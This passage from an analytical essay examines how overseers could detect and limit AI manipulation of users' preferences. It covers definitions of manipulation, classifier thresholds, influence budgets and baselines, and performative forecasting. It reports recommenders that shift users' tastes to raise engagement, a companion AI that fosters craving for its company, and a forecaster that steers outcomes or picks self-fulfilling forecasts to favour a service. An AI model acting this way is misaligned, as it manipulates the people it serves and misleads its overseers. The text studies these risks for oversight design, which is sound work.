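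Even separating beliefs from preferences takes some judgement. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that people's preferences have changed when only their beliefs about the world have. They find it debatable whether someone's preferences have changed when that person stops wanting breakfast after eating it. But they argue that anyone who models beliefs separately must still decide how beliefs should count. One option is to score outcomes as people would if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI gains nothing by deceiving them.

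Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard having the AI serve *informed preferences*, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder, as a partial solution. It covers learning and reflection, but preferences changed by drift, volition or adaptation may be no better informed than the old ones. For example, someone who has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment may have all the relevant facts. An AI designed to avoid causing such changes would need a way to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to do this.

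People also have opinions about how their own preferences should change, and an AI could forecast those opinions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two sorts. A *meta-preference* is about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be rid of one's own sexist instincts. A *preference-change preference* is about how preferences are acquired. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by going to operas, but object to acquiring it from subliminal messages. Forecasting these opinions seems to make legitimacy a question of fact. The AI could report that 80% of users would object to the way the companion will make them want its company, and the board could act on that figure without a theory of manipulation.

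The board would be wise to ask for the figure, but the figure can't settle the decision alone. Opinions about acceptable ways to change preferences are preferences too, and a month with the companion may change them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so somebody has to weigh the two. Asking what people would want after calm reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge at emotional moments. Franklin and colleagues also recommend preference-change preferences that favour methods that "are not manipulative", so the test still depends on the disputed word.

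### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Manipulate" is hard to define in purely factual terms because it both describes an act and condemns it. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such concepts *thick*, in contrast to *thin* ones such as "good" and "wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams held that the use of a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". An act must have certain features to be correctly called cruel, and its cruelty is usually a reason not to do it. Hilary Putnam used such words to argue against a sharp division between facts and values. When a historian calls a king exceptionally cruel, it is difficult to separate the description of his reign from the condemnation. If "manipulate" works in the same way, an AI that predicts manipulation is also making a value judgement.

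Other philosophers, such as R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, reply that the descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without thinking any worse of it, and will then avoid the word "lewd" or put it in scare quotes. A board member can likewise accept that a poster frightens smokers into quitting without telling them anything new, and still refuse to call it manipulative. On this view, the AI should forecast the descriptive part and leave the evaluation to the board.

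John McDowell doubted that the descriptive part of a word like "lewd" can stand alone. He argued that outsiders who could not even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word would struggle to predict which new cases insiders would apply it to, because those cases may have nothing in common that neutral language can capture. His argument could be right even if description and evaluation are distinct. Stephan Burton, for example, analyses "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This analysis separates the two parts, but the description alone doesn't determine which instances count.

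This dispute matters little to a board considering one service at a time. The AI can describe what the companion does, what users know about it and how they respond, and board members can apply their own concept of manipulation. But nobody can read a million conversations, so the service would need a program to screen them. If McDowell is right, no neutral rule will identify the manipulative ones. The program would have to predict how people who have the concept would apply it, and somebody would have to choose whose judgments it should predict.

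Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, would rather build thick concepts into AI systems from the start. They point out that someone who puts career before relationships produces the same preference data whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. Researchers have tried to repair such data by correcting for missing information or excluding choices made under addiction, but these repairs rely on outside judgements about what counts as full information or which conditions to exclude. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people value things and help to distinguish a considered change of mind from drift or manipulation. They describe the work as still mostly theoretical. If it succeeds, overseers will get more informative forecasts, but they will have to check the concepts in those forecasts as well as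 the scores.

### How much evidence is enough

Even if everyone agreed on what manipulation is, a program that flags it would need a rule about how sure to be before flagging something. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether such a rule is a value judgement. The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is known as *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They need more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

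Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide whether to accept them. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey can't both rely on a single verdict about whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe, because a mistake would have different consequences in each case. The forecaster in the fact–value division has a very similar role to Jeffrey's scientist.

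For example, a classifier could estimate the probability that the companion is manipulating the user in each of 1,000 conversations, with estimates that are accurate on average.

| Probability given | Conversations | Manipulative | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the service flags 200 conversations, including 115 innocent ones, and misses 40 manipulative ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 50, of which only 10 are innocent, but misses 85. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the total costs are 115 + 4 × 40 = 275 for the lower threshold and 10 + 4 × 85 = 350 for the higher one, so the lower threshold is better. If the two errors are equally bad, the costs are 155 and 95, and the higher threshold is better. In general, the service should flag a conversation when its probability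 exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which gives 0.2 when a miss is four times as bad and 0.5 when the errors are equally bad. The classifier supplies the probability, and the board supplies the costs.

Fornasiere and colleagues have a related reason for keeping the two apart. They count a classifier as having a preference if its designers artificially give one class double weight. If manipulative conversations had double weight during training, the classifier would output 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46, when the true probability was 0.3. The board would then see a number that mixes forecast and caution. It is better to put the extra caution into the threshold, where the board can see it.

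Jeffrey's reply works well for the choice of threshold, but less well for the decisions people make before there is any probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to these earlier decisions, using studies of dioxin in which pathologists disagreed about whether slides of rat liver showed tumours. Labelling conversations presents the same difficulty. Suppose that 30 of the 45 manipulative conversations in the middle group are guilt trips, in which the companion openly tells users how lonely it will be without them. If the people who label the training data decide that open pleading isn't manipulation, only 15 conversations in the group still count as manipulative. The accurate probability for the group then falls to 0.1, and neither threshold flags it. The board would see only the low probability, with no sign that the labellers had made a contestable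 choice.

Developers also cannot avoid the choice by giving the classifier only neutral data about preferences. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's nudges to exercise have the same formal structure, so a classifier that received only the states, transitions and scores would have to give both the same label. Carroll and colleagues think it quite plausible that AI systems will in practice learn nearly identical rewards for situations about which people have opposite intuitions. The classifier therefore needs facts about how the influence works, and several philosophers have tried to define manipulation in those terms.

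### Defining manipulation by its method

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum probably offer the most promising definition for an overseer. They equate manipulation with hidden influence, where the people influenced are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. An AI could forecast, without making a value judgement, that "70% of users will not notice that the companion steers them away from plans with friends." The idea has also appealed to lawmakers. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft of the European Union's AI Act that banned subliminal techniques, but only where these distort behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm.

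But much manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which their targets almost certainly notice. Requiring a hidden *intention* instead doesn't help much, because a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one. The companion's pleas wouldn't count as manipulation under either test if users understood that it was trying to keep them talking.

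Another definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reasoning. Read strictly, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis as films portray them, but not ordinary guilt trips, which give people something to think about. A looser reading covers any non-rational influence, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview. If appeals to emotion can count as rational, someone still has to decide which ones do, and the definition was meant to settle which influences are manipulative.

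A third group of definitions treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Some philosophers count a state of mind as faulty if the *influencer* thinks it is. This makes manipulation a fact about the influencer's mind, but it means that fanatics who sincerely believe what they spread are not manipulating anyone, and presumably neither is an AI that has no opinion about which emotions are appropriate. Others require the state of mind to actually be faulty, which requires a standard for good emotions and desires. Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that counterexamples have seriously weakened the definitions based on hidden influence and bypassed reasoning, and that the trickery account fails too.

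Three familiar practices show how much judgement these definitions leave to the overseers.

The Marlboro man advertisements linked cigarettes with vitality. Viewers knew that they were looking at an advertisement and what the company wanted, but they may not have noticed the association forming. Whether the influence counts as hidden depends on whether the company's aim has to be hidden or only the way the advertisement works on the viewer. Some of the disagreement about advertising is factual, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power. But better measurements of that power would not determine which part of the influence has to be hidden.

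A therapist may treat a patient's fear of spiders by gradually bringing the patient closer to them, and much of the effect doesn't come from argument. Under a loose reading of the bypassing definition, this treatment would count as manipulation even though the patient asked for it. An overseer could add an exception for consent, but someone would then have to decide whether a frightened or dependent patient can consent. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists assess this capacity by separating autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology.

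A preacher openly sets out to convert the congregation with a sermon that stirs up guilt and hope. A convert says, "I learned the truth", while the convert's family says that the church exploited a lonely person. The convert and the family may agree about everything that was said and done. An overseer applying the trickery definition of manipulation would have to decide whether the guilt was warranted, and therefore whether the convert had sinned.

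### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023) is a series of essays on what makes a change in values *legitimate*. Ammann argues that this depends on how the change comes about, whatever the new values are. In one example, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that jazz has something he can't yet hear, and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps supplying. All three end up with the same taste, so any objection to what happened to Elsa must be to the process.

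Ammann suggests that the relevant difference is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. The cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa, and Finley's case falls somewhere in between. Ammann presents this as a starting point rather than a complete account.

Testing whether people can leave is more useful to an overseer than the definitions of manipulation, because much of the test can be forecast. An AI could estimate how many users will try to give up the companion and how many will succeed. The test also produces sensible results in the hard cases. A patient who can end the treatment at any session is in a good position, while a convert's position depends heavily on how the church treats people who want to leave.

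The criterion doesn't set a threshold. If 90% of the users who try to stop succeed, the board still has to decide whether that is enough, and a mistake in either direction does harm. As Ammann states the problem, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so an overseer can't simply block every doubtful case. Legitimacy also can't depend on being able to turn back. Having a child changes what most parents want and can't be undone, but few people would call that change illegitimate. Ammann also grants that the criterion would forbid some changes for the better, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

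### Harm as something to predict

An overseer might give up on classifying preference changes and ask instead whether an action will hurt anyone. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI, "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" They list this question alongside whether steering left will avoid a collision between a car and a child. A camera could record whether the collision happened, but "harm" is at least partly evaluative, which is why Bengio and colleagues leave its definition to humans. People largely agree that a broken bone is a harm, and a new chatbot is unlikely to change their minds. But the chatbot may well change their views on whether craving AI company is a harm, a question on which they are less likely to agree.

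LawZero records value statements as things that people said, which offers a way to make the question precise. The Predictor can predict who would call the result harmful, rather than predicting harm itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that today's board would call the result harmful if it could see users as they will be a year from now, and 0.2 that those future users would. Both forecasts could be accurate. A guardrail that blocked any action with a probability of harm above 0.5 would stop the service if the board's judgment defined harm, but permit it if the users' judgment did.

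The designers could define "harm" as whatever the board called harm on the day it approved the definition. This would prevent the companion from loosening the test by changing its users, but it would also prevent the test from improving. Edelman and colleagues note that models built only on preferences struggle to tell moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from an arbitrary change in taste. A definition written by slaveholders might have counted their financial losses and ignored the people they enslaved, and a guardrail that kept to that definition would have continued to do the same.

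The board could instead review the definition every year. But if board members use the companion, or live among people who do, the companion can influence the definition through them. They could agree to disregard any change of mind that the companion caused illegitimately, but they would need to decide what counts as legitimate before the first review.

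## Measuring an AI's influence against what would have happened anyway

The board could reject any service forecast to change users' preferences too much. It would then not have to decide whether craving AI company is bad, or whether the companion would cause the craving legitimately. Some people already want AI to hold back in this way. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

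The idea seems to fit the fact–value division, because an AI can forecast the size of a change without judging whether the change is good. But people's preferences change all the time, so the board also needs to know how much of the change the AI would cause.

### Natural preference evolution

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing an AI's policy π with a policy of doing nothing, π_noop. A person's preferences over H steps form a path

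ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1})

and the *natural evolution* of those preferences is the probability distribution over such paths when the AI does nothing. A policy influences preferences if it changes that distribution:

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of craving AI company after a year with the companion, and a 30% chance without it, because friends use commercial chatbots. The companion is responsible for 30 of the 60 percentage points. Comparing whole paths can also show changes that don't appear in totals. If the companion made some keen users reluctant and an equal number of reluctant users keen, the share of keen users would stay the same, but the paths would differ.

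Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, found that personalised AI changed what participants did but not how they rated the AI, although one form of personalisation left them feeling more influenced. Researchers need a control group to detect an effect like this.

### Judging by the preferences people would have had

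One way to use the comparison is to score each step by the preferences people would have held at that time without the AI. In the notation of the DR-MDP, the AI maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Judging an AI by the preferences people would have had without its influence is better than judging it by their initial preferences, because the standard then includes changes of mind that would have happened anyway. The AI also gets no credit for approval it has produced itself.

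The natural course can be a bad guide, though, because it can make the AI's decision depend on how far other companies have already changed people. Suppose a session with the companion scores −1 by a user's present preferences and +1 by the preferences of someone who craves AI company, and having no session scores 0. If the user has a 30% chance of developing the craving anyway, a session scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, and the AI should hold off. If commercial chatbots raise that chance to 60%, the session scores +0.2, and the AI should go ahead.

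This standard does not prevent influence either. Parfit's would-be poet keeps his ambition if the AI never encourages him, so his natural preferences still favour pushing him into a career he will hate. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem with clickbait. Misleading headlines attract readers at first and later leave them disillusioned. Readers who never saw the headlines would have stayed trusting, so the AI keeps scoring clickbait as trusting readers would, even after it has destroyed that trust.

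A stricter rule permits only policies that leave the distribution of preference paths exactly as it would have been without the AI. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. The rule also forbids helping people improve their preferences more than they would have alone.

### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

A developer could instead let the AI influence people but penalize it for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users. Each user had preferences *u* and chose among items *x*, with engagement equal to the product xᵀu. The users then drifted towards preferences that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. They all started near one point on a circle of possible preferences, and users in two other regions of the circle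 made more predictable choices. A recommender that planned ahead could therefore gain engagement by moving users into one of those regions.

The forecasting model learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, with another 2,500 held back for testing. Its only inputs were what the recommender had offered and what users had chosen, which a real company would also know. It used these to infer each user's preferences and predict how they would develop under a recommender not yet deployed.

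For the natural course, the researchers would have liked to know how people's tastes develop when they can take in all the available content for themselves. No such people exist, so the experiment used a recommender that showed items at random. The penalised systems maximised the sum of three scores: engagement by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, with small discrepancies from rounding:

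| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty achieved the most engagement by changing users' preferences to match what it showed them. Judged by the users' initial preferences, its recommendations had about zero value. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by roughly 30%, which a company might not consider a small loss.

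The sums are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalised systems were trained on the same sum. Their high totals show that a developer can train a recommender to respect the penalty, but not that the sum measures what is good for users. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they gave the forecasting model the correct rule for how preferences lead to choices.

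The errors in the forecasts matter more for oversight. Measured against users' true preferences, the unpenalised long-horizon system scored −0.08 by initial preferences and −1.09 by natural preferences. When the researchers used the learned model instead, the scores were 1.28 and 2.05. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, so a board choosing between the two would have chosen correctly, but a board that required a fixed minimum score might have approved a system that fell below it.

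### Short horizons

Without a penalty, the short-horizon recommender changed users less than the long-horizon one. That suggests a simpler remedy, which is to train the AI to maximize only the reward from its next step. It then gets no reward for clicks that a changed user makes later, and it never learns strategies that need many steps to work.

But some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait by taking into account the later loss of trust, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may be long enough for a recommender to learn that addicting users increases its reward. A short-horizon system would also keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them. It would be less capable too, which matters for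 services such as therapy, where a difficult conversation may take weeks to show a benefit.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the AI plan ahead but remove the reward for anything it achieves by changing people. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily do harm through it. A user's preferences are one example. The AI chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value of

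U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the course that the delicate part would take under a default action ā. The AI therefore calculates its reward as if its action had left people's preferences on that default course.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person stayed on the path, in which case the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Its objective gives it no reason to push the person in or to help them out.

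This method would give the companion no credit for extra sessions that result from the craving. The companion would have no incentive to cause the craving, but could still cause it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an AI with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm. Their simulated recommender did not meet this condition. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

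For this reason, Carroll and colleagues also count accidental effects as influence. The board has similar grounds for counting them, since a user who craves AI company is in the same position whether or not the AI companion stood to gain from the craving.

The method also needs a default course for people's preferences, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set one. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume preferences stay as they are. Over more than one step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so designers would have to rely on simulated people.

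They must also decide which parts of the world are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. In their simulation, the recommender had no incentive to change users' tastes but did have an incentive to build their loyalty through good service. That distinction is reasonable for a news site, but with an AI companion, loyalty to the service may be hard to tell apart from a craving for AI company.

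### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount of influence directly, whether or not the AI has an incentive to exert it. Let π₀ be a baseline policy and *d* a measure of distance between preferences. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E[θₜ | π] is the preference state expected under policy π. A policy is admissible only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

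B is a budget for cumulative influence, and δ_max caps the influence at each step. If preferences are numbers, *d* can be the ordinary difference between them. If they are probability distributions over choices or rankings, Kanwal and Tran suggest standard measures of distance such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Suppose the board measures the wish for AI company on a scale from 0 to 1, with a cap of 0.06 on each month's gap from the baseline path and a budget of 0.3 for the sum of the gaps. In its first month, the companion raises users' wish for AI company 0.05 above the baseline, slightly less than the difference that Kirk and colleagues measured, and the gap stays at 0.05 for ten months. The gap is below the cap every month, but the gaps add up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the service fails. It uses up the budget in the sixth month and exceeds it in the seventh.

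Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. If the companion moved users a further 0.05 every month, the gap would reach 0.10 in the second month and exceed the cap. To limit speed, the board would have to measure how much the gap grows each month. Ten monthly additions of 0.05 would then each stay within the cap, but their total of 0.5 would again exceed the budget. With either measure, the budget catches an effect that looks harmless in any single month.

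Under this formula, a lasting change counts against the budget for as long as it persists, so even a tiny one will exceed the budget over a long enough period. A teacher who gave a child a lifelong love of reading would eventually exceed it, even though one whose pupils soon forgot everything might not. Averages can also hide influence. If the companion moved half its users up by 0.2 and the other half down by 0.2, the expected preference would not change, so the measured influence would be zero. The board could avoid this by calculating the gap for each user, or by comparing whole distributions as Carroll and colleagues do.

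### Choosing the baseline

All these methods compare the AI with something else, and the result can depend heavily on what that is. For example, the 5.83-point difference that Kirk and colleagues found was between two kinds of chatbot. The same difference would appear if, compared with no chatbot, the relationship-seeking versions raised the wish for AI company by 2 points and the others lowered it by 3.83, or if both raised it, by 8 and 2.17 points respectively.

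Here is the companion measured against four baselines, using invented figures for a user who does not crave AI company today but has a 60% chance of doing so after a year of the service:

| Baseline | Chance of craving AI company | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences today | 0% | +60 points |
| A weekly call from a human volunteer | 10% | +50 points |
| No service, with commercial chatbots still available | 30% | +30 points |
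| A commercial companion the user would otherwise buy | 70% | −10 points |

If the board allows up to 40 points of influence, the service fails against the first two baselines and passes against the others. The forecast for the companion is the same in every row.

Today's preferences are not a neutral baseline, because people change without AI and keeping their preferences as they are is a form of influence. If a teenager would probably have outgrown an online friend by the summer, an AI companion that keeps the attachment alive has influenced the teenager even though the preference stayed the same. Researchers who study AI side effects met this problem earlier. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out that a baseline fixed at the starting state counts all natural change as a side effect, which gives an AI a reason to prevent it.

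Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has an AI assistant that pulls them towards its record of their past values. Conditions keep changing, and people gradually learn values that suit them. When conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a user's values lag behind by

(v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

where *w* is how fast the user learns, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. With the paper's default settings, α and λ are equal, so users with an assistant lag twice as far behind as users without one. They also go on trusting the assistant, because it agrees with them. The model assumes that some values suit the times and that people move towards them, so it can't establish that the lag is bad. But it does show that an assistant can hold people back simply by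 being faithful to who they were.

Measuring against a world in which the AI had never acted causes a different problem, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls *offsetting*. If the companion encourages someone to join a choir, it moves that person away from the baseline, and a penalty on the distance then gives the companion a reason to talk them out of singing. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that such a baseline favours reversing past effects regardless of the harm this might do.

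Researchers can remove this incentive by restarting the comparison at every step and asking what would happen if the AI did nothing *from now on*. The AI's earlier influence then becomes part of the baseline and no longer counts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) emphasises that doing nothing may also be harmful. Once someone has relied on the companion every weekday for a year, its sudden silence could affect them more than another conversation would.

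In some settings it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A news feed has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Where nearly everyone already uses AI, the board can't choose a world without it. Comparing the companion with the chatbots people would otherwise use is more realistic, but it makes a manipulative service look acceptable whenever its competitors are worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, an AI that always hands the decision to a human. This may suit an assistant that books appointments, but it is hard to apply to a companion, because the conversation is the service.

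Education poses the opposite problem, because teachers set out to influence their pupils. If the baseline is no teaching, a good AI tutor would fail the test because it influences its pupils as a teacher should. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor instead. This is sensible, but it assumes that the human tutor's influence is acceptable, and it would count against an AI tutor that made children fonder of reading than human tutors do. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. An AI that left those preferences to develop as they would have without it would pass the test.

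### What a limit on influence can do

So the board can't avoid a value judgement by limiting influence. It has to choose a baseline, a budget, a cap, a time period and a distance measure. The distance measure determines whether a small shift in someone's politics uses up as much of the budget as a large shift in their taste in music. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and say that the choices reflect normative commitments as well as empirical assumptions.

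These judgements are still easier to protect from the AI than a judgement of the outcome. The board can make them before the service starts and publish them. If the board relied on users' later approval, the companion could improve its score by changing users more thoroughly. Under a limit on distance, greater change counts against the companion even if users come to like the result. This protection lasts only as long as the board keeps the limit fixed, or at least doesn't let users revise it after the companion has changed them.

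A limit applies equally to good and bad changes of the same size. Shifts of 0.05 towards violence and towards gardening would count the same unless the board had weighted them differently. In the recommender experiments, Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the natural course as a reason to investigate, since some of the policies they penalise may be safe. Kanwal and Tran would demand more of systems with more influence. The health service could follow both suggestions by approving a reminder app after a brief check and sending the companion to the full board, whose members would then have to judge the new preferences themselves.

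## Forecasts that change the preferences they describe

People's preferences may change because they use the companion service, as they might after a month of daily conversations, or because they have heard the forecast. A limit on influence compares a world with the service to a world without it, so it can miss the effect of the forecast, which can begin before anyone has used the service. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if announcing or using it alters the thing forecast.

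Opinion polls are the most familiar case. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe a "bandwagon effect", in which voters move towards the leading party, and an "underdog effect", in which they move towards a trailing one. They note that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* points out that the bandwagon effect can also draw people towards the most popular policy.

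### How a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to an authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a modern example in *Performative Prediction*. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. A prediction can also come true because people believe it, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 as a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

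Two 1954 papers answered Morgenstern, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Both papers showed that a public prediction can still be correct, as long as a small change in the announcement never causes a jump in the outcome.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a line drawn in a square. The horizontal axis shows the announced share of people, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the share that results. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, has to touch this diagonal somewhere. That point is a *fixed point*, where the forecast is correct once it has been announced.

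The argument guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. In an invented example, *q* is the announced share of people who will want AI companions a year from now, and R(q) is the share who actually will after hearing the announcement:

- R(q) = 0.2 if *q* is at most 0.4
- R(q) = 0.2 + 3(q − 0.4) if *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6
- R(q) = 0.8 if *q* is at least 0.6

| Announced share | Resulting share | Does the announcement come true? |
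|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | No |

Requiring accuracy rules out forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 but allows 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Whoever chooses among those three also decides whether a fifth, a half or four fifths of the population will want AI companions. An AI that favoured the companion service could therefore promote it without misreporting anything and still have a perfect track record. Perdomo (2025) similarly observes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that someone who looked only at the outcomes might conclude that such a forecaster had no influence and was simply very good.

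The announcement could also reverse the board's decision. Suppose the board scores each user who comes to crave AI company at −10, each other user at +10, and not launching the service at 0. If 20% of users come to crave AI company, launching scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = +6 per user. If 80% do, it scores −6. The board could therefore apply the same values to two accurate forecasts and approve the service in only one case.

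Three fixed points exist only because people react so strongly near the middle, where each extra point in the announcement adds three points to the result. If each extra point always moved the result by the same fraction of a point, only one announcement could come true. The board would therefore need to know how strongly people react before worrying about a choice between accurate forecasts. Strong reactions seem most likely where people want something partly because others do, as with a messaging app that is useless without friends on it.

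### Updating the forecast

The board might hope to avoid the choice by announcing a figure, observing what happens and announcing the new figure the following year. Machine-learning engineers do much the same when they retrain a model on fresh data. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced *performative prediction*, a framework for studying models that change the data they are meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the data that arise once people are using model θ. The framework distinguishes two ways in which a model θ* can be the best available:

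- *Performatively stable*: θ* has the lowest error of any model on D(θ*), the data that it produced itself.
- *Performatively optimal*: θ* has the lowest error when each model θ is judged on its own data, D(θ).

Engineers have no reason to replace a stable model, since no other model fits their data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. Another model might have a lower error on the different data it would produce, but nobody would find this out by retraining.

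In the example, retraining means announcing last year's result. A board that starts at 0.51 will then announce 0.53, 0.59, 0.77 and 0.8, while one that starts at 0.49 will announce 0.47, 0.41, 0.23 and 0.2. A two-point difference in the first announcement, which could easily be sampling error, becomes a 60-point difference in what people want. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data, here people's preferences, respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably well behaved.

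Perdomo later showed that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond to them, but that these predictions may be useless. In one example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast can match the event's actual chance. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting 0% would lower the event's chance to 1% and the expected squared error to 0.01.

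A forecaster can therefore improve its accuracy by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means predicting people better as they are. An AI rewarded for accuracy would have an easier task if nearly everyone wanted AI company, or almost no one did, than if people were evenly divided. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) mentions the extreme case, that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

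### Rewarding honest forecasts

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. This holds only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose an AI announces a probability *q* that a typical user will come to want AI company, and the true probability then becomes 0.3 + 0.5q. The only announcement that comes true is 0.6. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

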